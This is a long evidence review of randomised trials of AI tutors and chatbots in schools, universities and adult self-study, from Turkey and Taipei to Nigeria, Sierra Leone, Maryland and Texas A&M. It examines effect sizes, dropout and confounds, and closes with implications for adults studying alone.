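The result for personalised explanations may matter more to people who study alone, because "explain what I did wrong" is an obvious request to make of a chatbot. Learners liked these explanations more than the bare answer but scored almost the same with either. Being told about a mistake takes less effort than correcting it, and the learning seems to come from that effort. The bare answer also worked fairly well for such simple feedback. Learners who see it after an attempt can compare it with what they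 wrote, whereas many pupils in Turkey saw it instead of making an attempt.

The 0.24 SD advantage calls for caution. If the tutor made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The tutor gave no advantage on questions that went beyond the practised skills, and the test came within minutes. Spending the extra six minutes on more problems might have helped as much, which Asher and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test. The learners were adults who lacked the skill, which is rare in this research, but they were paid $4 for about 20 minutes' work and did not have to come back the next day.

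### Choosing the next problem in Taipei

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues, including Hamsa and Osbert Bastani from the Turkish trial, tested a way to choose what a learner practises next, which most language-model tutors don't do. Pupils at ten Taipei high schools took a five-month Python course with video lessons, practice problems and a chatbot that would not give answers. One group got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other, an algorithm picked the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

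Both groups had the same chatbot. The trial therefore can't show whether the chatbot helped anyone, only what better-chosen problems added to it.

The algorithm describes each pupil, in each module of the course, with three numbers: how many serious attempts a problem takes at the start, how few it will take once the pupil has learned as much as they are going to, and how quickly they get from one to the other. The gap between the pupil's present level and final level shrinks with each problem solved, and a harder problem shrinks it more. If the gap starts at 1, each solved problem multiplies it by

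e^(−s × (1.2 + d))

where s is the pupil's learning speed and d is the difficulty, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. The designers set the cut-offs by hand. Pupils should get easy problems while the gap is above 0.6, medium ones from 0.6, hard ones from 0.4 and very hard ones from 0.2.

For a slow learner with a speed of 0.2, each easy problem multiplies the gap by 0.79. Three of them reduce it from 1 to 0.49, and the learner moves up to a medium problem, which reduces it to 0.31. A hard problem then reduces it to 0.17. The ideal order for this learner is easy, easy, easy, medium, hard, very hard. For a fast learner with a speed of 0.5, the ideal order is easy, medium, very hard. A fixed order would bore the fast learner or be too hard for the slow one.

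Because a pupil's learning speed isn't known in advance, the algorithm starts with profiles based on earlier pupils and a prediction of whether this pupil will be fast or slow. After each problem, it compares the number of attempts the pupil needed with the number each profile predicted, and gives more weight to the profiles that came close. This is the same Bayesian reasoning as in knowledge tracing, but with a sliding scale instead of learned or not learned. The algorithm then simulates the next ten problems many times for each possible difficulty, and picks the difficulty that keeps the pupil closest to the ideal order.

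The number of times beginners submit code is a poor measure of how much they are struggling, because they almost never get it right the first time and some resubmit after each small fix, such as a comma. A language model can count only the submissions that changed the code's logic. That count explained 14% of the variation in pupils' results, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions.

Pupils took the final exam on paper, with no devices in the room. Those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing, although chance could just about explain the difference between the two groups. Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling. That conversion is rough for a Python exam, because it is based on how much pupils usually gain in a year on general tests.

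The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 pupils who enrolled. The largest group the researchers excluded was 154 final-year pupils, whose course ran on a faster timetable and was half over before the algorithm was working. Including them lowers the gain to about 0.11 SD and makes chance a more plausible explanation for it. Dropouts and exclusions were nearly equal in the two groups being compared, so they are unlikely to have produced the gain.

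Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. That extra effort accounts statistically for almost the whole gain, perhaps because people keep trying for longer when a problem is nearly within reach. The study doesn't prove that the effort caused the gain, because the researchers randomised the order of the problems and not the effort. They also randomised the chatbot's teaching style, using three sets of instructions based on different theories of learning, and found no clear difference in exam results. At least in this course, what pupils worked on mattered more than how the chatbot taught them.

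### Ordinary chatbots at Middlebury College

The gain of 0.28 SD in Contractor and Reyes's experiment came from a plain chatbot with no teaching features. The undergraduates, at Middlebury, a selective college in Vermont, wrote essays about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. Those allowed to use AI had a ChatGPT account open, while the rest had Google, Wikipedia and the college library. On a surprise test a week later, which everyone took without help, the AI group was still ahead by 0.21 SD.

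The second test's result is less certain than the first's, because chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time even if AI had no effect. But more students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts that test's gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, so cheating can't explain the gain that remained a week later.

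Students with and without AI both worked for about 33 minutes, but those with AI spent about 5 percentage points less of their time writing and about 4 points more reading and searching. They also enjoyed the work more.

To see whether the type of use mattered, a research assistant read each student's ChatGPT conversations. Of the students who used AI, 61% had it only explain things or otherwise work with them, 9% had it only do the work, usually by drafting the essay, and 27% did both. Students who handed over the work got far higher marks on their essays than students without AI, by 1.5 SD. A week later, writing without help, they did slightly worse than the students who had never had AI, by 0.24 SD. Students who had used it for explanations were still ahead of those who had never had it, also by 0.24 SD.

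This comparison was not randomised. Students chose how to use the chatbot, and those who let it write the essay may have been less interested in the topic or more tired that day. About 70 students used the account they were given, so this group, at 9%, was only six or seven people, and their lower score on the second test could easily be due to chance.

Better evidence comes from experiments that gave everyone the same AI tool and randomly steered some people towards learning from it. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, including the Turkish one. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.14 SD when pupils had to take notes, 0.18 SD with the Turkish hints, 0.22 SD with written guidance and 0.78 SD with a structured series of prompts. The other two found no gain. In one of those, written guidance got students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.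 So how people use a chatbot seems to affect what they learn, but telling them to use it well works only some of the time.

Observational studies of AI use mostly agree. Learners who ask for hints do better when working without help than those who ask for answers. Programmers learning a new library do better when they have the AI explain its code than when they leave the work to it. Among Chinese secondary pupils, using AI lowered exam scores mainly for those who finished their homework fastest.

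### AI tutors against teaching by people

In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active learning, in which students spend class working on problems and discussing them instead of listening to a lecture. They reported that students learned more with the tutor. Active learning is generally a good way to teach, so this is a harder test than the Turkish study's comparison with a textbook. But Contractor and Reyes point out that students chose how long to spend with the tutor, so the result doesn't separate the effect of better teaching from that of a different use of time. Harvard students are also unusually good at learning from almost any kind of teaching.

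*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a trial that Google and the maths platform Eedi ran with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or a Google model, and a person checked each of the model's messages before it was sent. Pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time after a chat with the supervised AI, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The advantage over hints is solid, but there might be no advantage over human tutors, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

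The human supervisors approved about three-quarters of the AI's messages while changing at most a character or two. They most often stepped in because the model kept asking questions after a pupil had understood, and the pupil got fed up. An adult studying alone at home would have no supervisor to make those corrections.

### Why the results differ

These trials can look as if they contradict one another, but they measured different things.

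| Trial | What the comparison group had | Time | When the unassisted test came | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, answers (Bastani and colleagues) | Textbook and notes | Set by the class session | Same session | 17% lower |
| Turkey, hints (same trial) | Textbook and notes | Set by the class session | Same session | No difference |
| US adults (Asher and colleagues) | Written explanations | Nearly double with the tutor | Minutes later | +0.24 SD |
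| Taipei (Chung and colleagues) | The same chatbot, with problems in a fixed order | Up to the pupils, and longer with adaptive problems | End of a five-month course | +0.15 SD |
| Middlebury (Contractor and Reyes) | The web, without AI | At most 35 minutes | Straight away, then a week later | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |
| Harvard (Kestin and colleagues) | Active learning in class | Up to the students | After the lesson | Higher |

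The Taipei result looks smaller than the Middlebury one largely because its comparison group also used the chatbot. It measures the gain beyond whatever the chatbot had already done for both groups, so ranking the designs by the last column would be a mistake.

How learners use the time AI saves also matters. At Middlebury, students couldn't leave early if ChatGPT finished the essay, so they spent the time it saved on reading. At home, learners might spend that time on television or sleep. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes say their results don't imply that AI will raise learning overall. The Chinese pupils who lost the most were the ones who finished fastest, as one would expect if the harm comes from the time saved.

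The Turkish and Middlebury results are the hardest to reconcile, because both studies gave students an ordinary chatbot for a limited time and found opposite effects. The most likely reason is that the chatbot replaced different kinds of work. The Turkish pupils were practising what the exam tested, so a pupil who copied the answer lost that practice. The Middlebury test asked about facts and ideas, and writing the essay was only one way to learn them, so a student who got help with the essay could spend longer reading about gene editing. The Middlebury students could also win prizes based on their test scores, and more of them used AI to explain things than to write. No trial has varied these features one at a time, so this explanation fits the evidence but is unproven.

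If this is right, a chatbot's effect will depend on what someone is studying. An ordinary chatbot may well help someone prepare for a certification that tests networking terms with multiple-choice questions. But people learn skills such as balancing accounts or writing code by doing them, and asking a chatbot for the answer removes that practice.

Little is known about how long the gains last. Of the 88 studies Adak and colleagues examined, only 34 measured any result for the learner, and very few tested people again later. Someone training for a job will still need the skill in six months, and apart from the Taipei trial, none of the trials in the table comes close to testing that.

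### What the designs that worked have in common

In most of the designs that raised unassisted scores, learners had to try a problem before getting help. The tutor for US adults and the one in UK schools both started a conversation only after a wrong answer, so the help addressed a mistake the learner had made. The Turkish chatbot, by contrast, would answer pupils who hadn't tried the problem. Middlebury is the exception, since students there could ask ChatGPT anything at any time and still gained.

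The tutors also offer help unprompted, so they reach learners who would never have asked for it. Pupils in the Tennessee trial, for example, seldom turned to Khanmigo after a mistake. After helping, the tutors send the learner back to the problem. In Taipei, pupils couldn't move on until their code worked. Among people using the tutor for US adults, those who fixed more of their mistakes did better on the test, but this may only be because more able people fixed more mistakes.

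The difficulty of the work has to suit the learner, and the evidence for this is clearer because the Taipei study tested it separately. Breaking a hard problem into smaller questions, as in the dog daycare exchange, similarly adjusts the difficulty within a single problem. Asher and colleagues expect this to help little with easy problems, or with learners so far behind that even the smaller questions are too hard. They suggest that such learners may need to be taught the basics first, and many adults with weak maths will be in that position.

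These tutors also had the right answer in advance, in material that people had prepared or checked. The tutor for US adults had the correct equation and a written explanation, the Taipei chatbot had the solution code, and the UK model had notes on the misunderstanding behind each wrong answer. A learner using a general chatbot for an unfamiliar subject lacks this safeguard and will find it hard to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

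Asher and colleagues note that teachers could write the smaller questions for common mistakes in advance, and that making people retry until they succeed doesn't require AI. Their tutor cost about 12 cents per person for three problems, so price is unlikely to stop a training provider from offering one.

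## Results for disadvantaged pupils and students

Most of the trials described so far report mainly average scores, which can rise even when a tool does little for the learners who are furthest behind. Four larger trials show more about disadvantaged learners. Two took place in state schools in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and one in American schools with many poor pupils. The fourth, at a large public university, included a separate analysis of first-generation students, the first in their family to go to college. Pupils gained in all three school trials, but the university students' grades fell.

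### After-school English sessions in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in nine public secondary schools in Benin City. Pupils aged about 15 came to the school computer lab after lessons for up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free general chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Each session covered a topic from the English curriculum. A teacher gave the pairs an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, then walked around to keep them on task. The teachers had three days of training and did not teach the lesson themselves.

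At the end, pupils who had been offered the sessions scored 0.31 SD higher on a paper test than those who had not. That figure slightly overstates the programme's effect, because some questions covered AI and computers, which the sessions gave pupils a chance to learn about. On the English questions alone, the gain was 0.24 SD. The most convincing result is a gain of 0.21 SD on the schools' ordinary English exam, which the researchers did not write and which covered much more than the sessions did.

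All first-year pupils could sign up, 52% did, and the researchers chose among them by lottery. The volunteers weren't clearly stronger than their classmates, as they had done slightly better in one exam before the programme and slightly worse in the next. But the researchers had no data on the home lives of pupils who didn't sign up, so we can't tell whether the poorest stayed away. They also chose only schools with computer labs, which probably excluded the poorest schools.

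Half of the comparison group and more than a third of the programme group missed the final test. Unequal losses like these can distort a result, so the researchers discarded the surplus pupils from the programme group, first from the top of the score range and then from the bottom. The gain stayed positive both times. A bigger worry is that much of the result depends on one large school with a third of the pupils. Without it, the overall gain falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. De Simone and colleagues point out that a smaller sample makes the estimate less certain, but that doesn't explain why it nearly halved.

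The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the extra teaching time. The programme group was offered 18 hours of additional English and attended about 13, while the comparison group had only its normal lessons. Thirteen extra hours with a teacher and a textbook, without AI, would probably have produced some of the gain.

De Simone and colleagues doubt that extra time explains much of the gain, because the groups averaged 30 pupils and human tutoring has little effect in groups that large. They also cite work on older teaching software which suggests that extra time is not the main cause of gains in countries with weak schools. These arguments are reasonable but rely on other studies, and the researchers propose a new trial in which some pupils get tutoring from teachers without any technology. They also cite an after-school programme in India that used older adaptive software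 and raised Hindi scores by 0.23 SD in four and a half months, which is about the same as the Nigerian gain in English but took three times as long.

The World Bank describes the gain from the six weeks as worth 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The figure is so large partly because, by the same conversion, pupils in Nigeria typically gain only about 0.16 SD in a year. The paper also predicts gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full year of sessions, which assumes that later sessions would teach as much as early ones.

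### Replacing half the maths lessons in Sierra Leone

A trial in Sierra Leone compared classes that spent the same time on maths with and without a chatbot. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools. Fab AI led the evaluation. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. Those classes used it in two of their four weekly maths periods for eight weeks, while the others had four ordinary lessons a week.

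In each session, teachers set the topic, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and led a class discussion afterwards. One pupil typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles each lesson. A monitor in each school charged the devices and dealt with technical problems. Google and Fab AI had asked for 12 hours of use and expected much less, but the classes averaged about 15 hours.

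Classes with Gemini scored 0.258 SD higher on a maths test, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The range of plausible effects is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, because the researchers assigned whole classes, and only 48 of them. The Gemini classes started 0.17 SD behind, and the estimate adjusts for earlier scores, as is standard. Without that adjustment, the gain is 0.22 SD and chance could explain it. Google was testing its own product, but it published its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and mark the tests.

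Unlike the pupils in Tennessee, who practised maths but rarely wrote to Khanmigo, these pupils exchanged 113,344 messages with Gemini, 97% of them on topic. Conversations aimed at getting a solution fell from a quarter of the messages in the first week to 1% by late November. Another Google model sorted the conversations, so the exact shares are uncertain, but such a large drop suggests that pupils learned how to use the tutor, probably with some help from their teachers.

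The pupils who were already ahead gained the most. Each additional SD in a pupil's starting maths score added 0.195 SD to the gain. So a pupil who started one SD above the average gained roughly

0.250 + 0.195 ≈ 0.45 SD

and one who started one SD below gained roughly

0.250 − 0.195 ≈ 0.06 SD

Results also differed by grade. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 pupils did 0.08 SD worse than classmates without Gemini. Grade 8 covers the same topics as grade 7 in more depth, so the older pupils had already met most of the material. The tutor may be better at strengthening maths that pupils have half learned than at introducing new topics. That is only a guess, since just 16 of the classes were in grade 7, but it fits Asher and colleagues' expectation that a questioning tutor helps little when even the smaller questions are too hard.

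Google and Fab AI acknowledge that new educational tools often widen gaps, and suspect that weak motivation, digital skills and reading hold back the pupils who start behind. In their own data, however, weak readers gained about as much as stronger ones, possibly because pupils worked in pairs and only one of the two had to read well.

### AI that advises a human tutor

With Tutor CoPilot, a person does the teaching and the AI never talks to the pupil. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it for *Tutor CoPilot* (2025) in nine schools in the southern United States that receive federal funding for pupils from low-income families. The 1,013 pupils were below grade level in maths, and two-thirds came from economically disadvantaged homes. The company FEV Tutor tutored them by text chat during the school day.

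The researchers gave about half of the company's 783 tutors an extra button. When a tutor pressed it, a language model read the last ten messages, with names removed, and suggested three replies based on different strategies, such as a hint, a simpler question or a worked example. The tutor could edit a reply, ask for another or ignore them all. Inexperienced tutors tend to say "Good job" or give away the answer after one failed attempt. To offer them better replies, the designers had recorded how experienced teachers reason about pupils' mistakes and built that reasoning into the model's instructions.

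Both groups of pupils had the same human tutoring, so any difference between them comes from the AI's advice. The researchers measured whether pupils passed a short quiz at the end of each session, which they had to pass to move on to the next topic.

| Pupils whose tutor was | Passed without Tutor CoPilot | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Any tutor | 62% | 66% |
| Among the lowest-rated | 56% | 65% |
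| Among the least experienced | 61% | 68% |

Pupils of the weaker tutors gained most. When their tutors used the tool, they did at least as well as pupils whose stronger tutors didn't use it. Pupils of the best tutors gained little. Tutors using the tool also asked pupils to explain their reasoning about 10% more often and gave less empty encouragement.

The 4-point average gain includes sessions in which the tutor never used the tool. Wang and colleagues estimate a gain of 14 points in sessions where tutors did use it, which implies that even paid professional tutors used it in under a third of sessions.

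There is little evidence that pupils learned anything lasting. The quiz came straight after the lesson, and the 2024 version of *Tutor CoPilot* reported no significant gain in end-of-year maths scores, although two months was a short time in which to find one. The later version projects that a full year with the tool would add 0.024 SD, about one percentile point. The tool costs only about $20 a year per tutor, but that doesn't include the cost of the tutoring itself. FEV Tutor had gone out of business by January 2025, according to J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, although other companies have since adopted the idea.

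### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland built an AI assistant that answers questions from a course's own materials. Before offering it to all 40,000 students, the provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test it, as Barshay reports. In autumn 2025, Liu's team randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the tool to their course sites. The instructors taught 2,379 undergraduates in subjects ranging from biology to English. Students whose instructors added the tool got a link and some guidance, and could choose whether to use it.

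Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, found that final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with the tool than in other sections of the same course. That loss is about as large as the gain from good human tutoring. Across the full sample, which also compares instructors of similar but not identical courses, the loss is 0.29 SD, and a difference that large would occur by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 SD figure.

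Students in the sections with the tool also viewed fewer pages on the course site, were active there on fewer days, and participated 0.90 SD less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Liu and colleagues think the tool displaced the activities that students normally learn from. Users of the tool were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructor fewer questions. Of their requests to the tool, 74% were for information, an explanation or a solution, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

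The main problem with this explanation is how few students used the tool. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), the education professor Brendan Bartanen points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so just once. If the whole loss came from the students who used it, each of them would have lost

0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

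which would take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. A few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly do that. Bartanen argues that the main claims are at best unsupported, since a tool that hardly anyone used should have had almost no effect.

The loss could have other causes. A link on the course site may have led students to think that AI was welcome in that course, and they may then have used ChatGPT, which the university's logs don't cover. Instructors may have relied on the tool and done less themselves. The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance, because there were only 30 instructors for 2,379 students, and instructors differ in how strictly they mark and how many online quizzes they set. If those with the tool happened to set fewer quizzes, their students would have recorded less participation even without it. Comparing sections of the same course removes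 differences between subjects but not these differences between instructors.

The Maryland trial is weak evidence that the AI tool itself lowers grades, and stronger evidence that adding such a tool to a course site does not raise them. It provides little evidence about tutors that withhold answers. Instructors could switch the tool to a mode that guides students towards the answer, but Bartanen notes that only two had it on at the end of the term.

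First-generation students with access to the tool lost more than twice as much as other students, in both the full sample and the same-course comparison. Students whose parents went to college may have other people to ask when they stop asking the instructor, which would fit Liu's account. But uneven marking or fewer quizzes could also hurt students with less support at home, so the gap doesn't show which explanation is right. Liu and colleagues found only limited evidence that the effect differed between other groups. Students with the lowest high-school grades were, if anything, keener to use the tool than those with the highest, the reverse of the usual pattern with optional software.

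### Liu's study of younger pupils

Liu also led the Arizona study of Goblins, the maths tutor whose more frequent users scored higher than similar pupils. He told Barshay that he released the two studies together to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad. In Arizona, teachers set the work, often for pupils who were struggling, whereas nobody at Maryland had to use the tool. The Arizona tutor reached many pupils who are usually hard to engage, including those with disabilities and those still learning English.

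The Arizona and Maryland results don't really conflict. Liu did not assign the Arizona pupils at random, so their higher scores don't show that they learned anything from Goblins. The Maryland trial was randomised, but few students used the tool. The clearest difference is that take-up was higher in Arizona, and the most likely reason seems to be that teachers there set the work.

### Supervision, time and the teaching it replaces

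The four randomised trials differed in most of the ways that might matter:

| Trial | Who oversaw the AI's use | Learning time | What the comparison group had | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | A teacher in the room | Up to 18 extra hours | Ordinary school, no extra sessions | +0.24 SD in English |
| Sierra Leone | The class teacher | No extra time | Ordinary maths lessons | +0.26 SD in maths |
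| Tutor CoPilot | The tutor, who decided what to send | No extra time | The same tutoring without AI | 4 points more passes on quizzes |
| Maryland | Usually nobody | Up to the student | The same or a similar course without the tool | −0.37 SD in the same course, −0.29 SD overall |

A teacher was present wherever pupils gained, but this doesn't establish that supervision caused the gains. Burns (2026), in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, argues that the best arrangement combines teachers with AI, citing the Nigerian and Tutor CoPilot trials among others. Every pupil who had AI support in those two trials also had a teacher or tutor, so the trials can't show how pupils would have done with the AI alone.

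Supervision clearly gets people to use a tool. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils completed at least 12 hours, while 85% of the Maryland students with access never opened their tool. It is less certain that supervision also helps people learn more per hour. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's research brief *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* concludes that human oversight improves engagement but not achievement. However, in the Indian trial with lab supervisors, pupils gained more than the extra practice would predict. The difference may be due to what supervisors do. In the American reading trials, helpers mainly offered encouragement, whereas teachers in Nigeria and Sierra Leone ran sessions that followed the curriculum and gave pupils a starting prompt.

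Pupils in Sierra Leone gained without extra time, so extra time can't be necessary for a gain. What the AI replaces matters more. In Sierra Leone, it replaced lessons in a country where qualified teachers are scarce. At Maryland, if Liu and colleagues are right, it replaced questions to an instructor, quizzes and discussions, which are probably worth more than an ordinary lesson in an overstretched school. A chatbot as good as a middling teacher would therefore help the pupils in Sierra Leone but harm the students at Maryland.

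In the Tutor CoPilot trial, the same tool helped pupils of weak tutors much more than pupils of strong ones. This is the only direct evidence from within one trial that AI helps more where teaching is weaker. De Simone and colleagues also cite an older study in El Salvador, in which adaptive software worked well where teachers were poorly qualified. Comparisons between countries are much weaker evidence, because Port Loko and Maryland differ in far more than the quality of teaching.

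### Whether the gaps narrowed

Within most of these trials, the gaps between learners widened. In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, pupils who started ahead gained most. Poorer pupils in Nigeria also gained, but less than those from better-off homes. The researchers judged home background from things like phones, computers, internet access and parents' education. De Simone and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that the sessions were often among the poorer pupils' first experiences of using a computer, which may have held back their gains. At Maryland, first-generation students lost more than other students.

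There are exceptions. In Nigeria, girls started behind boys and gained more, but the study included a low-scoring girls-only school, which makes this result hard to interpret. In the Taipei programming course, beginners gained most. *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, published by the American think tank AEI, adds that pupils at lower-tier schools in Taipei gained more than those at elite schools.

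The Taipei result suggests that matching problems to each pupil's level may stop gaps from widening. The software there kept slower learners on easier problems until they were ready to move up. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, every pupil worked on the same topic, whatever they already knew. No one has tested the two approaches against each other, so the difference in results might instead come from the subject or the pupils.

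A programme can widen the gap between its stronger and weaker pupils and still narrow the gap between them and richer pupils elsewhere. The Nigerian sessions raised scores at every level in nine public schools. If only schools like those had the programme, their pupils would catch up with richer pupils. If every school had it and well-equipped schools used it better, the gap between richer and poorer pupils would widen. Access to the tool may therefore matter as much as differences in how fast pupils learn from it.

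Tutor CoPilot narrowed the gap between pupils with good tutors and pupils with weak ones. All the pupils in the trial were behind in maths and most came from low-income families, so the trial can't show whether the tool would help them catch up with better-off children, who might also use it.

### Which results might apply to adults

None of these trials involved adults training for a job, and none tested what participants remembered months later.

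The Nigerian trial used the same kind of free, general chatbot that an adult can open on a phone. A page of instructions turned it into a tutor, and anyone can copy those. It is harder to reproduce at home the fixed time, partner, computer and teacher who kept pupils working. De Simone and colleagues also cite a trial in Ghana that comes closer to self-study. Pupils there used an AI maths tutor on their own for an hour a week, through a messaging app on a phone, and their scores rose by 0.36 SD compared with pupils who had no access. That is encouraging for people without a laptop, but the pupils were given the phone and the time to use it, and the comparison group may not have done any extra maths.

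The Maryland students are the closest in age and situation to adults training for skilled jobs. They were working towards a credential, and the tool was optional. Adults at a community college would probably use an optional chatbot about as rarely. The loss in grades is a less reliable guide, and it would not apply to someone who has no course or instructor to neglect. For a warehouse worker who wants to learn bookkeeping and can't afford a class, the alternative to the chatbot is a library book or nothing.

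Tutor CoPilot could be more useful to training providers than to learners. A charity that relies on volunteers or new instructors could give them the same kind of prompts very cheaply, and the least experienced volunteers would probably benefit most. So far, the evidence is limited to better performance on short quizzes in school maths.

In the Sierra Leone study, pupils who started well behind gained almost nothing from 12 or more hours with a patient, question-asking tutor and a teacher nearby. Adults with weak basic skills, such as those who struggle with percentages, shouldn't expect to pick up accounting the same way. They would probably do better to start with percentages, but a general chatbot won't necessarily tell them so unless they ask.

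## Adults teaching themselves with a chatbot

Adults who study alone have to do the work a college would otherwise do for them. Suppose a shop worker with a phone, an old laptop and no degree wants a job in IT support and studies for CompTIA A+ after her shifts. On an evening course, the college would choose the exam, put the topics in order, correct her mistakes, test her and expect her to attend every week. A general chatbot helps a great deal with some of these tasks and hardly at all with others.

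### What a course normally does

Choosing the wrong goal can waste months. A chatbot can explain what IT support staff do all day and how A+ compares with other certifications, and one with web search can look through local job adverts. But it mostly answers the question it gets. If a learner asks how to pass A+, she will probably get a study plan, whether or not anyone nearby hires people with A+ but no experience. A friend in the trade might bring up local hiring without being asked.

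A chatbot can put a subject's topics in order and produce a 12-week plan in seconds, but a beginner can't judge the plan. If it spends three weeks on printers and leaves out security, she may not find out until the exam. A learner studying for a CompTIA exam can paste in CompTIA's list of what the exam covers and ask for a plan based on it, but someone who just wants to "learn computers" has no such list.

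Chatbots are good at finding mistakes in work that a learner shows them, but they can't correct a mistake she never types. If she thinks memory and storage are the same thing, she has no reason to ask about the difference, and she could read several correct explanations without noticing her mistake. A teacher would probably notice the confusion the first time she talked about running out of memory for her photos.

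A chatbot can write and mark practice questions for as long as a learner likes. The questions tend to follow what she has just discussed, so they are easier than an exam that mixes topics. Her own sense of how well she is doing is also unreliable. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, people liked personalised explanations of their mistakes but learned no more from them than from seeing the correct answer alone.

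Chatbots help adults least with sticking to their studies, because nothing happens if a learner stops opening the app. Most people who start free online courses don't finish them, and adults studying with a chatbot probably have no more spare time than those people had.

### Three days with ChatGPT at Texas A&M

Few experiments leave adults to study alone for more than an hour or two. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three consecutive days studying how large language models work. They randomly assigned some students to use only the free version of ChatGPT. The others could use anything except a language model, including textbooks, YouTube and friends.

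Nobody taught either group. At the end, the students took a 28-question multiple-choice exam with one page of notes. Everyone who finished got $50, and the top tenth got another $150.

Students with ChatGPT scored 0.56 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.48 for those without it, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. But 20 people dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, while 9 left the group with it. Anand and Idan treat this difference as a finding in itself, arguing that students without ChatGPT thought the work less worthwhile. The students who left the group without ChatGPT mostly blamed illness or schedule conflicts.

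The unequal dropout makes the gap in scores hard to trust, because the averages include only people who took the exam. If the students who left were mostly struggling, the comparison group's average is too high and ChatGPT helped more than the scores suggest. If they were mostly able students with other things to do, the average is too low and ChatGPT helped less. For example, if 70 people finished without ChatGPT and the 11 extra dropouts would have averaged 0.75, including them would raise the comparison group's average from 0.48 to about 0.52 and halve the gap.

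*The GPT Surprise* (2024) found that students in a free online coding class for beginners became less engaged when the course offered them GPT-4. Only 14% of the students offered it used it before the midterm exam.

The Texas students were also well placed to succeed. They were used to studying, most already wanted to learn about language models, and they knew it would be over in three days. The shop worker would need many weeks of evenings to complete A+, and nobody would be paying her to finish.

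Anand and Idan looked separately at novices, whom they defined as students who got fewer than 8 of 15 questions right on a test beforehand. Novices seem to have gained no clear advantage from ChatGPT over similar students without it. Those who had ChatGPT and no other help averaged only 0.38 on the final exam. This analysis was exploratory, and the formal test found no reliable difference by prior knowledge. But the pattern makes sense, since people need to know something about a subject to ask a good question or notice an incomplete answer.

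### A list of topics and an extra hour a day

Anand and Idan also randomly assigned some of the novices with ChatGPT to receive a roadmap listing the essential topics in a sensible order, and others to study for four hours a day instead of three.

| What the novices with ChatGPT got | Average exam score | Spread of scores (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| A roadmap of topics | 0.45 | 0.14 |
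| An extra hour a day | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The roadmap is the most promising result for people studying alone, although chance would produce a difference this large between 5% and 10% of the time. It seemed to help most among students poor at using ChatGPT, and it narrowed the spread of scores. The students could have asked ChatGPT for a roadmap, so those without one either didn't ask or got less out of its answer. The researchers who wrote the roadmap presumably also knew what the exam would cover. The shop worker can fairly get the same advantage from CompTIA's published list of exam topics.

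The extra hour gave novices a third more study time without raising their scores, and some found it frustrating. Three more hours in total is a small test, but it suggests that hard work may not make up for poor direction.

A fourth group of novices could study together, but Anand and Idan don't report their scores. Those scores would be useful because a study partner is one of the few free kinds of help.

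### Skill in using AI

A skill that Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence predicted how much students gained from ChatGPT, while their grades did not. The skill consists of asking precise questions, checking the answers, and following up until they are useful. Novices could gain more than advanced students, but only if they had this skill.

It is unclear how Anand and Idan measured students' skill at using ChatGPT. They first say that students rated their own skill in a survey, then that they inferred it from students' behaviour. They also didn't assign the skill at random, so it may reflect something broader, such as being a careful student. Liking ChatGPT was only weakly correlated with skill at using it (0.26), so enthusiasm is a poor guide to who will do well.

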